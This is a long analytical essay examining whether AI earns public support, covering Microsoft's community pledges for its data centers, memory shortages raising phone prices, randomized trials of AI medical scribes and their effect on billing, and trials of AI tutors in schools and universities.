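Microsoft had a plan for dealing with complaints about electricity bills a week before Nadella spoke at Davos. On January 13, 2026, the company's president, Brad Smith, announced five promises to the places where it builds, owns and runs data centers (Microsoft, *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Hours earlier, President Trump had called on big technology companies to "pay their own way" (Plautz, *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs*, 2026).

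Smith rejected the suggestion that AI will be so beneficial that the public should help pay for its electricity, calling it "both unfair and politically unrealistic". His position fits poorly with Nadella's argument at Davos a week later. Smith evidently thought the neighbors would want Microsoft to cover the costs however much good AI did, which is closer to what mining companies learned.

Microsoft promises to ask utilities and state commissions to set its electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, including new infrastructure. It also promises to tell utilities its power needs early, contract for that power in advance and pay for the upgrades its sites require. In Wisconsin, it supports a special rate that would charge "Very Large Customers" the cost of their electricity. In the Midwestern power market, MISO, it has signed contracts to add 7.9 gigawatts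 of generation, which it describes as more than double its current consumption there.

New generation is the best answer to the auction problem, because more supply brings the price down for everyone. But a plant under contract isn't necessarily running, and how much power it supplies depends on its type. Microsoft doesn't give the mix of plant types. Solar panels produce perhaps a quarter of their maximum output over a year, so 7.9 gigawatts of solar would supply about 2 gigawatts on average.

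Microsoft aims to use 40% less water for each unit of computing by 2030 and to put back more water than it takes, within the same water district. Its newer data center designs recirculate their cooling liquid and don't need drinking water for cooling. It has also promised to publish water use for each of its US data center regions.

The 40% target is for efficiency and doesn't limit total water use. If Microsoft doubled its computing and met the target exactly, it would use 20% more water. The promise to replace water nominally offsets this, but some kinds of replacement are more useful to a town than others. Fixing a leaking pipe returns water to the public supply right away. Restoring a wetland, which also counts, helps the groundwater over a period of years, so it does little for a town during a dry August.

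**Jobs.** Microsoft says a data center typically brings thousands of jobs during construction and hundreds afterwards. It signed an agreement with North America's Building Trades Unions to train more workers near its sites, and it is expanding a program with community colleges for people who want to run the equipment. It didn't promise a number of jobs or a share for local residents, so nobody will be able to tell whether it has kept its promise on jobs.

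**Taxes.** Microsoft won't ask towns to lower their property taxes. Its model is Quincy, a farming town in Washington State where it has built more than twenty data centers since 2008. Property tax revenue in the county rose from about $60 million to more than $180 million over two decades, and the town's poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023. Quincy also opened a medical center while other rural hospitals were cutting services. Microsoft can't claim all of the improvement, because poverty also fell nationally over that decade, though by much less, and other things changed in Quincy too. Quincy is still the strongest evidence in the plan, since a town of that size would struggle to raise so much money any other way.

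The promise covers local property taxes but not state sales taxes, where the tax breaks may be larger. A company could keep the promise in every Texas town and still make full use of the state's multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption.

**Training and charities.** Microsoft offers free AI training through schools, libraries and chambers of commerce, along with money for local nonprofits and a staff member in each major data center community to work with local leaders. This is the only one of the five promises that has much to do with AI being useful, since the other four would make just as much sense for data centers that didn't run AI.

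Nadella discussed the plan himself in his June keynote at Microsoft's Build conference. After going through the five promises, he said that only by living up to them would the company "earn the permission to go ahead and innovate and build", according to Business Insider's *Amid Data Center Backlash, Microsoft CEO Tries to Reassure Communities*. At Davos, he had said the industry must earn permission by making AI useful. The two conditions are compatible, since national support could require useful AI and a building permit could require being a good neighbor, but Nadella used "permission" for both without distinguishing them.

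He also said that the new cooling systems use about as much water as a single restaurant. Even if that is right, the figure covers only water used in the building. Many power plants also use water, so a data center with dry cooling can still increase demand for water elsewhere.

### What is binding, and what Microsoft has delivered

Microsoft made its promises in a blog post, which does not bind the company as a contract with a town would. The first promise also depends on state commissions, which must approve any higher rate Microsoft asks for. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the company would achieve its goals.

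Microsoft said it wanted to put the promises into practice in the first half of 2026, and it took some easily verified steps. The agreement with the building unions was in place from the start. In April, Microsoft's *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026) extended the plan to Ontario and Québec and promised "full cost recovery" for electricity there. By May the company had a one-page version for residents, *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026), which lists paying rates "high enough to cover our electricity costs". GeekWire's *Microsoft responds to AI data center revolt* (2026) reported that Microsoft had also said it would announce partnerships with particular communities in the first week of July.

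These are mostly agreements and announcements. Many of the best results Microsoft cites, including those in Quincy, come from work it began before January 2026, so they show what the company can do, but they aren't evidence of the plan's effects.

In November, Noelle Walsh, who runs Microsoft's cloud operations, told a conference in Houston that the company didn't want other customers to pay for its growth and would bear the costs itself, according to 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)承诺自行承担数据中心电力成本 今年拟斥资1170亿美元扩建AI基础设施* (2026). The same week, CBS News' *Microsoft data center in Washington state brings "a kind of boom"* (2026) reviewed the pledges again in a report from Quincy, where Microsoft's data centers have worked out best.

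No outside body seems to have checked whether Microsoft's data centers have raised household electricity rates. This would be hard to check because residents see only the rate on their bill, not what it would have been without the data center. Someone would have to go through each utility's costs and decide which ones the data center caused. The promise on water is much easier to test, and regular figures for each region would be a good early sign of whether Microsoft is serious.

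Faith groups in Indiana asked Microsoft to put 1% of its data center costs into a binding community fund. Barrientos reported in *Microsoft Silent After Church Groups Seek 1% of Data Center Costs* that the company had not answered months later. Microsoft planned to spend $117 billion in 2026 on infrastructure for AI and cloud computing. One percent of that would be almost $1.2 billion, which the company can afford. A fund like this would also give residents a commitment they could enforce, which is what most people wanted in the Rainey Center's poll.

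In defense of Microsoft's approach, full property taxes on a large data center could well be worth more to a town than a fund, and elected officials decide how to spend them. A payment negotiated with whichever group asks first might go to well-organized residents and miss those who live nearest to the noise.

### Other pledges, and rates with the force of law

The Information's *Why Amazon and Microsoft Are Taking Communities’ Side Against Utilities* reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and other developers have been offering towns and regulators more money in return for approval, and that some have sided with consumers against utilities that wanted the public to pay part of the cost. In October, Microsoft and other large technology companies formed a coalition to deal with the effects of data centers, according to Scott's (2026) *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Joins New AI Data Center Coalition*.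 So local opposition has made approval more expensive for companies even where it hasn't stopped a project.

Companies disagree on how much government help they should get. OpenAI had been pushing for federal incentives for large AI projects. Smith told reporters in January that he supported federal help with permits and land but not electricity subsidies.

Several large technology companies have also signed a pledge with the White House to limit the effect of data centers on other customers' electricity prices, for example by paying for network upgrades or buying additional generation. Spencer and Singh describe the pledge as "voluntary and non-binding", whereas companies have to pay state or provincial rates.

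| Measure | Who it covers | What they pay | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's plan | Microsoft's own data centers | Full cost of service, if regulators agree | Not by itself |
| White House pledge | Companies that signed | Upgrades or new generation | No |
| Virginia's new rate | Users above 25 megawatts with steady demand | Minimum charges and exit fees | Yes, from January 2027 |
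| Hydro-Québec's proposal | Data centers above 5 megawatts | About twice what large customers pay now | Yes, if approved |

Virginia's minimum charges and exit fees protect other customers if a data center leaves early or uses less power than it reserved, a risk that a promise to cover costs can easily leave out. Suppose a utility builds $400 million worth of lines for a data center and plans to recover the money at $20 million a year for 20 years (ignoring interest). If the company leaves after five years, it has paid $100 million, and other customers pay the remaining $300 million. An exit fee makes the company pay that remainder. A minimum charge covers the similar shortfall when a data center reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 40.

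Rates like these also apply to every large user, including companies that promised nothing. That helps Microsoft, because a company that volunteers to pay more is at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. The public would also be relying on a regulator instead of Microsoft's goodwill. Microsoft's lobbying for special rates could therefore be the most valuable part of its plan, as long as it supports strict rates when the details come up for a vote.

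### Dearer phones and computers

People would still pay for the AI boom when they buy a phone, even if an electricity plan worked perfectly. AI chips need a lot of fast memory, and the companies that make it also supply memory for phones and computers. The IEA reports a shortage of the memory AI chips use and expects it to last through at least the end of 2027.

The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the world's available memory capacity. It expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

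For someone who buys a $400 phone every three years, a 29% increase adds $116, or about $39 a year. That would nearly cancel the $42 that the household in the example saved when the data center was cheap to serve. Part of the rise in the average price may come from cheap models disappearing, so any particular phone could go up by less.

None of Microsoft's five promises covers this cost, and it is hard to see how a promise to a town could. People everywhere pay it, even in countries with hardly any data centers, and they have no planning commission to complain to.

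People who buy the cheapest phones are hit hardest. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. A farmer like the one in Nadella's Davos example will find it harder to afford a phone.

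## AI note-taking in the clinic

At Davos, Nadella used a visit to the doctor as his example of AI that benefits everyone. AI transcribes the conversation, enters it in the patient's record and adds "the right billing code", so the doctor can spend more time with the patient. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said this serves "the payer, the provider, and the patient". The payer is usually an insurer or a government program such as Medicare, and the provider is the doctor or hospital.

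He made several claims here that researchers can check separately:

- the software saves doctors time
- doctors spend the saved time with patients
- the notes and billing codes are right
- payer, provider and patient all gain

There is decent evidence that AI note-taking saves doctors a little time, but hardly any on whether that time goes to patients. Billing complicates the claim that everyone gains, because a higher-paid code brings the provider more income at the payer's expense.

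### How an AI scribe works

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. The doctor tells the patient about it and starts recording, often on a phone. Speech recognition produces a transcript, and a language model then selects what belongs in the note. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of a patient who mentions chest pain, digresses about a grandchild's soccer game and then mentions shortness of breath. The scribe has to connect the two symptoms and omit the digression.

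*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how Microsoft's DAX Copilot works in a Stanford emergency department. Within minutes of the recording, the software fills in the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The doctor can combine this draft with other text, and a separate entry confirms that the doctor told the patient about the recording and reviewed the draft.

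To prepare the bill, a medical coder then reads the note and assigns standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and the services provided, which go to the insurer as a claim. Software that suggests codes is already widespread, and newer tools may assign them without a human coder, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026).

Errors can enter at every step. Speech recognition can get the name of a drug wrong, and the language model can leave out a symptom or add something nobody said. A coder or coding tool that relies on the faulty note may then bill for the wrong thing. The doctor is supposed to catch these errors, but an omission is hard to spot because the rest of the note looks fine. Checking carefully also uses up some of the time the scribe saves.

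### How much time doctors save

The journal NEJM AI published two randomized trials in late 2025. In the first, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 238 UCLA outpatient physicians from 14 specialties into three groups. One group got DAX Copilot, another got its rival Nabla, and the third wrote notes as usual. The two-month trial began on November 4, 2024. Physicians turned on DAX in 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%.

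In the second, researchers at the University of Wisconsin gave a scribe called Abridge to 66 clinicians, 48 of them physicians. The clinicians were randomly assigned to start in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). The trial lasted 24 weeks and included only people willing to use the software.

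A much larger study followed in April 2026. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, tracked 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems. Of these, 1,809 got a scribe, which was DAX, Abridge or a third product, Ambience. Most had chosen to have one, so this wasn't a randomized trial. The researchers compared how each group's working time changed and attributed the difference to the scribe.

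The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each estimate is. The ranges for the Wisconsin trial come from Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

| Study | Product | Change in time on notes | Change in exhaustion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | DAX Copilot | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −0.32 on a 0–4 scale (−0.55 to −0.08) |
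| Lukac and colleagues | Nabla | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) | −0.23 on a 0–4 scale (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Afshar and Baumann | Abridge | −22 minutes a day (−33 to −10) | −0.44 on a 1–5 scale (−0.62 to −0.25) |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Several | −16 minutes per 8 scheduled hours (−18.3 to −13.7) | Not measured |

Microsoft's product saved no measurable time at UCLA, though the result is compatible with anything from a saving of about 25 seconds a note to a small increase in time. Physicians using Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. But the comparison group also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla saved about 23 seconds a note.

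That average includes the 70% of visits in which nobody turned Nabla on. If all the time saved came from the other 30%, Nabla saved about 78 seconds in each of those visits. Low use probably explains much of the gap between the two trials, because the typical Wisconsin clinician used Abridge for around 71% of notes.

The hospital's publicity somewhat overstated the Wisconsin result. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that clinicians saved 30 minutes a day on notes, but the researchers found a saving of 22 minutes. They did find that clinicians worked half an hour less a day outside normal hours, but a few extreme observations inflated that figure. Without the top 3% of observations, the reduction fell to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. Rotenstein and colleagues found no clear drop in after-hours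 work either.

The 16-minute reduction compares adopters with everyone else. Before any statistical adjustment, adopters' time on notes fell by about 7 minutes per eight scheduled hours, while everyone else's rose by about 7. A doctor who adopted a scribe would have noticed only the 7-minute drop. Total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes, less than the 16 for notes, perhaps because doctors spent some of the time saved checking drafts or answering messages.

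Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half their visits saved more time on notes, about 27 minutes, but only 32% of adopters used it that much. Nadella would presumably want the rest to use it as often, but they might not save as much time if they did, since people tend to keep using a tool when it suits their work. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one physician credits DAX Copilot with saving about two hours a week, while another calls it "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

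Other rollouts also point to small savings. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes one involving 3,442 physicians. Users cut their note time from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes a visit and nonusers from 5.0 to 4.7, so users saved 12 seconds more per visit. At Providence, a large health system, note-taking time fell but after-hours documentation declined only gradually, according to AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence’s ambient AI*. In a 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, the pooled estimate of the effect on time is too uncertain to rule out an increase.

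Human scribes set a higher standard. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that they reduced documentation time by 36% in one program at two emergency departments. Emergency departments differ from ordinary clinics, and human scribes cost much more, but the AI products in these studies evidently fell some way short of doing all the work a person does. Both randomized trials used software from late 2024 and early 2025, and current versions may be better.

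### Why doctors feel less exhausted

The evidence that AI scribes make doctors feel better is stronger than the evidence that they save time. Physicians with DAX Copilot reported less exhaustion even though they saved no measurable time. They also rated their workload about 40 points lower than the comparison group on a 400-point scale. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%.

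Professional fulfillment, the other main outcome in Wisconsin, rose by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The 95% interval just excluded zero, but the researchers didn't count this as a significant improvement because they had set a stricter threshold to account for testing two main outcomes.

A third randomized trial, in which clinicians tried two scribes in turn, also found less burnout and shorter note times, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*. Many articles cite a more dramatic result, a fall in burnout from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. It comes from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), which surveyed clinicians before and after but had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall the scribe caused.

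Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved is unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout seen in earlier research. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from memory at the end of the day. Listening without typing could help too.

But some of the reported improvement may come from enthusiasm for the scribes. Doctors know whether they have one, and those who wanted one and didn't get it may give more negative answers. Doctors also aren't very good at judging how they spend their time. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), the vast majority of physicians believed that the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but the largest measured savings were among those who had been spending the most time on notes.

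Even so, the benefit is probably real. Three randomized trials of different products found it, and in Wisconsin it was large enough that enthusiasm alone seems unlikely to explain it. Nearly all of the ten clinicians interviewed there said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took the software away. Patients would gain if the software kept doctors in practice, but the trials were too short to show whether it does.

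### Are the notes and codes right?

UCLA physicians said both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors. On a five-point frequency scale, their ratings averaged 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla. The most common problems were omissions and wrong pronouns. A wrong pronoun is usually harmless, but it can matter if the note confuses a patient's symptoms with a spouse's.

They reported one mild safety event. That is reassuring about common harms but is weak evidence about rare ones. Physicians used a scribe in roughly 15,000 visits during the trial. If scribes seriously harmed one patient in every 10,000 visits, a trial of that size would produce one or two cases on average, and could easily produce none. A case would also be counted only if someone noticed that the note had caused the harm.

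In Wisconsin, an AI model graded 7,966 notes on a five-point scale. It gave them 4.99 for being easy to understand, 4.44 for accuracy and 3.97 for pulling information together. A fluent note with a mistake is in some ways worse than a clumsy one, because a busy doctor is more likely to sign it. An AI grader may also overlook the same things as an AI writer, so these scores don't replace having doctors compare notes with recordings.

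Nadella's claim about "the right billing code" has some support. Professional coders in Wisconsin checked 6,110 notes, half of them written with the AI scribe, for how well the documentation matched the diagnosis on the bill. The AI notes scored 6.87 out of 10 and the others 5.94. However, diagnosis codes describe what is wrong with the patient, while insurers are complaining about a different code, which records how complex or long the visit was. Payment for an office visit depends mainly on that second code.

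GAO found few independent studies of how accurate these tools are. It also noted that some products don't store the recording or transcript, which makes notes harder to check later.

### Who pays for better notes

US doctors bill most office visits at one of several levels. Suppose a patient comes in about high blood pressure and the doctor also adjusts her diabetes medicine. A doctor writing the note late at night might mention only the blood pressure and bill for a level 3 visit. An AI scribe records both, so the doctor can bill the same visit at level 4. One level is worth perhaps $10 to $40, according to Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*.

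Researchers at UCSF studied 1,565 physicians and nearly 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. Physicians who adopted an AI scribe billed for 5.8% more work, measured in the units Medicare uses to set payments, which was worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates. Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* reports that the researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from extra services and how much from fuller notes and coding. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated a smaller gain of $167 a month, or about $2,000 a year, before the cost of the scribe.

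Vendors report larger gains. Axios mentions a case study in which a product from the AI company Suki raised revenue by as much as $1,000 a month per provider, six times what Rotenstein and colleagues found. Companies that sell scribes partly on revenue should expect insurers to notice.

The Wisconsin hospital system saved more by replacing people. The number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who stopped using one. Nadella later said this kind of job loss would make AI lose its social permission.

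Insurers say AI is already raising costs across the whole system. Blue Health Intelligence, which analyzes data for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, estimated that AI-enabled hospital coding added $2.3 billion to spending over three years, according to HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). That figure covers hospital coding in general, so it can't be attributed to scribes. Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports that in July PwC projected a 9% rise in medical costs for employer health plans in 2027 and called AI coding tools the fastest-rising driver. The fastest-rising driver isn't necessarily the largest, and AI may account for only a small part of the 9%.

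Providers apparently agree with insurers in private that AI scribes lead to more expensive billing codes. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) came out of a January meeting of health systems, insurers, investors and technology companies. Caroline Pearson, the institute's director, told Trang (2026) of STAT News that participants considered it "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity". The providers' agreement carries some weight because they had no obvious reason to concede the point.

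Trilliant's own data are less decisive. At six health systems that adopted scribes, the share of established patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. But scribes became common only near the end of that period, and the billing rules changed in 2021. Across US physician offices, the share billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. Much of the increase at the six systems would probably have happened without scribes.

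Providers defend themselves by arguing that doctors used to bill for too little. Trilliant's research chief makes this case in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, attributing the underbilling to incomplete notes and the fear of being charged with fraud. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to other causes of rising billing codes. It also accuses insurers of inflating diagnoses themselves, citing an official estimate that this contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans in 2025.

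The argument about earlier underbilling is plausible, because doctors leave things out of notes they write in a hurry and the UCSF researchers found no rise in rejected claims. But an insurer's software can accept a claim that overstates the visit. To settle the question, coders could review a sample of recordings and choose a billing level for each without knowing what the doctor billed. Trilliant argues that scribes make such audits easy because they create a record of the visit, but this only works if the company keeps the record.

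The hospitals' complaint about insurers may well be justified, but it has no bearing on whether scribes lead to overbilling.

Even if every new code is correct, the insurer pays more for the same care. If 100 out of 1,000 visits move up a level at $25 each, it pays the provider $2,500 more. A patient who hasn't met her deductible pays the $25 herself, and others may pay through higher premiums. Fuller notes could save insurers money later by preventing a repeated test or a missed diagnosis, but none of these studies shows that they do.

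Insurers have begun to respond. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically lowered many claims at the top two billing levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the level billed, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*. Advisory Board (2026) lists cutting payment rates as another option. Lower rates would hurt clinics that can't afford a scribe, because they would be paid less per visit even though they hadn't billed at a higher level.

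### Would a patient notice?

A patient probably wouldn't notice any extra time. If a doctor who sees 16 patients in eight scheduled hours divided the 16 minutes saved on notes equally among them, each would get one more minute. Rotenstein and colleagues didn't measure where the time went, but they found that adopters saw about one extra patient every two weeks, or roughly two dozen more visits a year for each clinician. Those visits help people waiting for an appointment, but they don't give other patients more time with the doctor.

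The patient might well notice that the doctor was looking at her instead of a screen. This is the most appealing part of Nadella's example, but the evidence for it is thin. HealthDay's *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Linked to Reduction in Burnout* reports that clinicians in the 30-day study rated their own ability to give patients undivided attention about 2 points higher on a 10-point scale. Patients interviewed in Wisconsin described their clinicians as more attentive and their explanations as clearer, but only 20 of the 856 patients invited took part, and people who volunteer for an interview about AI may like it more than most.

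Better evidence may come from a study listed in the public register ISRCTN. The entry, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, describes a plan to compare the experiences of patients whose physicians had DAX or Nabla with those of patients whose physicians had neither.

Few patients object to being recorded. Fewer than 10% declined at UCLA, and only 22 people did in the whole Wisconsin trial.

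Neither NEJM AI trial tested whether scribes make patients healthier. UCLA Health says longer studies still need to measure the effects on the quality, cost and experience of care. This gap matters because Nadella listed "health outcomes" first among the things he said AI must improve. A scribe could improve health indirectly, for instance if a fuller note reminds the next doctor to follow up on a symptom. It could also harm a patient by omitting an allergy. Either effect would probably be small, and detecting it would take a very large trial. AI that reads scans or recommends treatment could affect health much more directly, so it would be a better test of Nadella's condition.

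For now, clinicians get most of the benefit: their work is less exhausting, and they save perhaps 15 minutes a day. Hospitals gain a few thousand dollars a year per doctor before paying for the software, and considerably more where they no longer need human scribes. Insurers mostly get larger bills. Patients may get a more attentive doctor, but they have little reason to credit AI for it, let alone the data center that produced the note.

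## AI tutors in schools and universities

Nadella listed education second, after health, among the outcomes he said AI must improve. Results from large randomized trials of AI tutors range from a useful gain in math to a sharp drop in university grades. The gains were clearest where teachers built whole lessons around the tutor. Most students seldom asked the tutor for help when doing so was optional.

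### How an AI tutor works

If a student types 3x + 5 = 20 into an ordinary chatbot, it tells her that x is 5 and probably shows the working. An AI tutor usually runs on the same kind of language model but has instructions to hold back the answer. It might ask what she could subtract from both sides, then choose its next hint based on her reply. Older tutoring software could give hints too, but Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* explains that it picked them from prewritten responses, so it struggled with unexpected questions.

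Holding back the answer matters because a student who is given it can finish her homework without learning anything. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without it. A version limited to tutor-style guidance avoided this harm. The best test of an AI tutor is therefore how well students do without it after they have used it.

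### Measuring learning in standard deviations

Different trials use different tests, so researchers convert the results into standard deviations, which measure how spread out scores are. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students are within one standard deviation of the average.

If a math test has an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations is 2.6 points. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, provided none of her classmates improved.

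Press reports often convert these gains into years of schooling, which is less reliable. BusinessDay reported that students in Nigeria gained the equivalent of 1.5 to 2 years in six weeks. Such figures depend on how much students learn in an ordinary year. The less they normally learn, the more years the same gain is worth. A trial in Sierra Leone equated a gain of 0.26 with 1.2 to 1.7 years, which implies that a typical year adds only 0.15 to 0.21. For a study in Arizona, the research organization Accelerate equated 0.11 with three months. By the Sierra Leone standard, 0.11 would be six to nine months.

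### Four trials

In mid-2024, about 800 students in their first year of senior secondary school in Nigeria used Microsoft's Copilot in after-school English classes, according to ICTworks. Teachers started each session with a suggested prompt, helped students as they worked and led a short reflection at the end. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a 2025 World Bank paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reported a gain of 0.23 standard deviations in English, the main outcome, after six weeks. Most people quote the gain of 0.31 on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, where students who had been using Copilot had an obvious advantage.

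Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI ran an eight-week trial with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). They randomly chose half of the math classes in each school and grade to use a Gemini tutoring feature in two of their four weekly lessons. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Math scores rose by 0.26 more in these classes than in classes with standard lessons.

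Google has an interest in this result, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Teachers in both groups also had the same training, so training can't explain the gain. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

Oreopoulos and Low followed roughly 2,500 remedial math students in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. The students had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions practicing on the website Khan Academy, where they could ask an AI tutor called Khanmigo for help. The other grades had their usual remedial sessions. The gain was about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and about 0.08 in the second year.

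Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers a higher figure. He writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. That number is reasonable for a school that can keep students in the program all year. But Khan Academy practice without AI seems to produce about the same gain per hour, so neither figure is strong evidence for Khanmigo.

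Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 University of Maryland undergraduates in fall 2025 for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that they randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses. Instructors chose which course materials the assistant could use and whether it would act as a tutor or answer questions directly. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in sections of the same course without it.

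The last column of the table shows where each result would put a student who would otherwise have been in the middle, assuming a bell curve.

| Trial | Students and length | What teachers did | Comparison group | Effect | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria | About 800, 6 weeks | Led after-school sessions | Students outside the program | +0.23 in English | 59th |
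| *Teaching with Gemini*, Sierra Leone | 1,763, 8 weeks | Planned and led lessons | Standard math lessons | +0.26 in math | 60th |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | About 2,500, 2 school years | Supervised remedial sessions | Usual remedial math, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in math | 52nd to 53rd |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | 2,379, 1 semester | Set up the assistant for their course | Same courses without the assistant | −0.37 in final grades | 36th |

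The effects aren't perfectly comparable. Oreopoulos and Low measured their gain against the spread of scores among all students in the schools, including those who didn't need remedial math. Struggling students' scores probably vary less, so the same gain in points would be a larger effect if measured against the spread of their scores alone.

### Did the assistant really lower grades in Maryland?

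The Maryland result is weak evidence of how using an AI tutor affects students. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) reports that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. Only two instructors had it in tutor mode at the end of the term. The rest had left it on the default setting, which gives direct answers.

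If the assistant affected only the people who used it, their grades would have to fall by 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, to produce the average drop. That would take a middle-ranked student to the bottom 1% of the class. Participation in online course activities also fell, by 0.90 standard deviations, which by the same calculation means a drop of 6 standard deviations per user. Opening a chatbot a few times before an exam would not cause drops that large.

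Any effect must therefore have come mostly from something other than use of the assistant. Students may have taken its presence on the course page as a sign that AI was acceptable, and turned to ChatGPT instead. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, notes that students had access to other AI tools. Instructors with the assistant may also have run their courses differently.

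Chance could also explain the drop. Instructors generally decide their own students' grades, and with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could move the average. Comparing only sections of the same course reduces the differences between courses but leaves even fewer instructors. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

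Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Inside Higher Ed, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university has put off offering the assistant to everyone. That seems right, since the trial does show that making a chatbot available in a course doesn't get many students to use it.

By contrast, students learned more in a larger university trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which covered about 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed AI tools for problems in their own courses, including tools for role-playing exercises or feedback outside class hours. The trial was too small to show which tools worked.

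### Why the other results differ

Researchers offer several explanations for the gap between the results in Sierra Leone and Tennessee. The two trials can't show which is right, because each compared a whole package with what students would otherwise have had. The package in Sierra Leone included Gemini, a structured lesson, work in pairs, new devices and a staff member at every school to charge them.

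In both African programs, a teacher led students through their work with the AI. Tennessee's remedial sessions also had a teacher or specialist in the room, so supervision alone isn't enough. The difference may be that the lesson in Sierra Leone consisted of working with the tutor, while students in Tennessee had to decide to ask for help.

In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal tested this in 83 government boarding schools in India. All of the schools had Khan Academy, but the level of support varied, and students learned much more in schools with more structured support. That trial tested practice software, however. For AI tutors, Stanford SCALE's research summary *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* reports that adding human oversight has improved engagement but not achievement. The results may differ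 because an adult who reminds students to log in helps less than a school that reorganizes its lessons.

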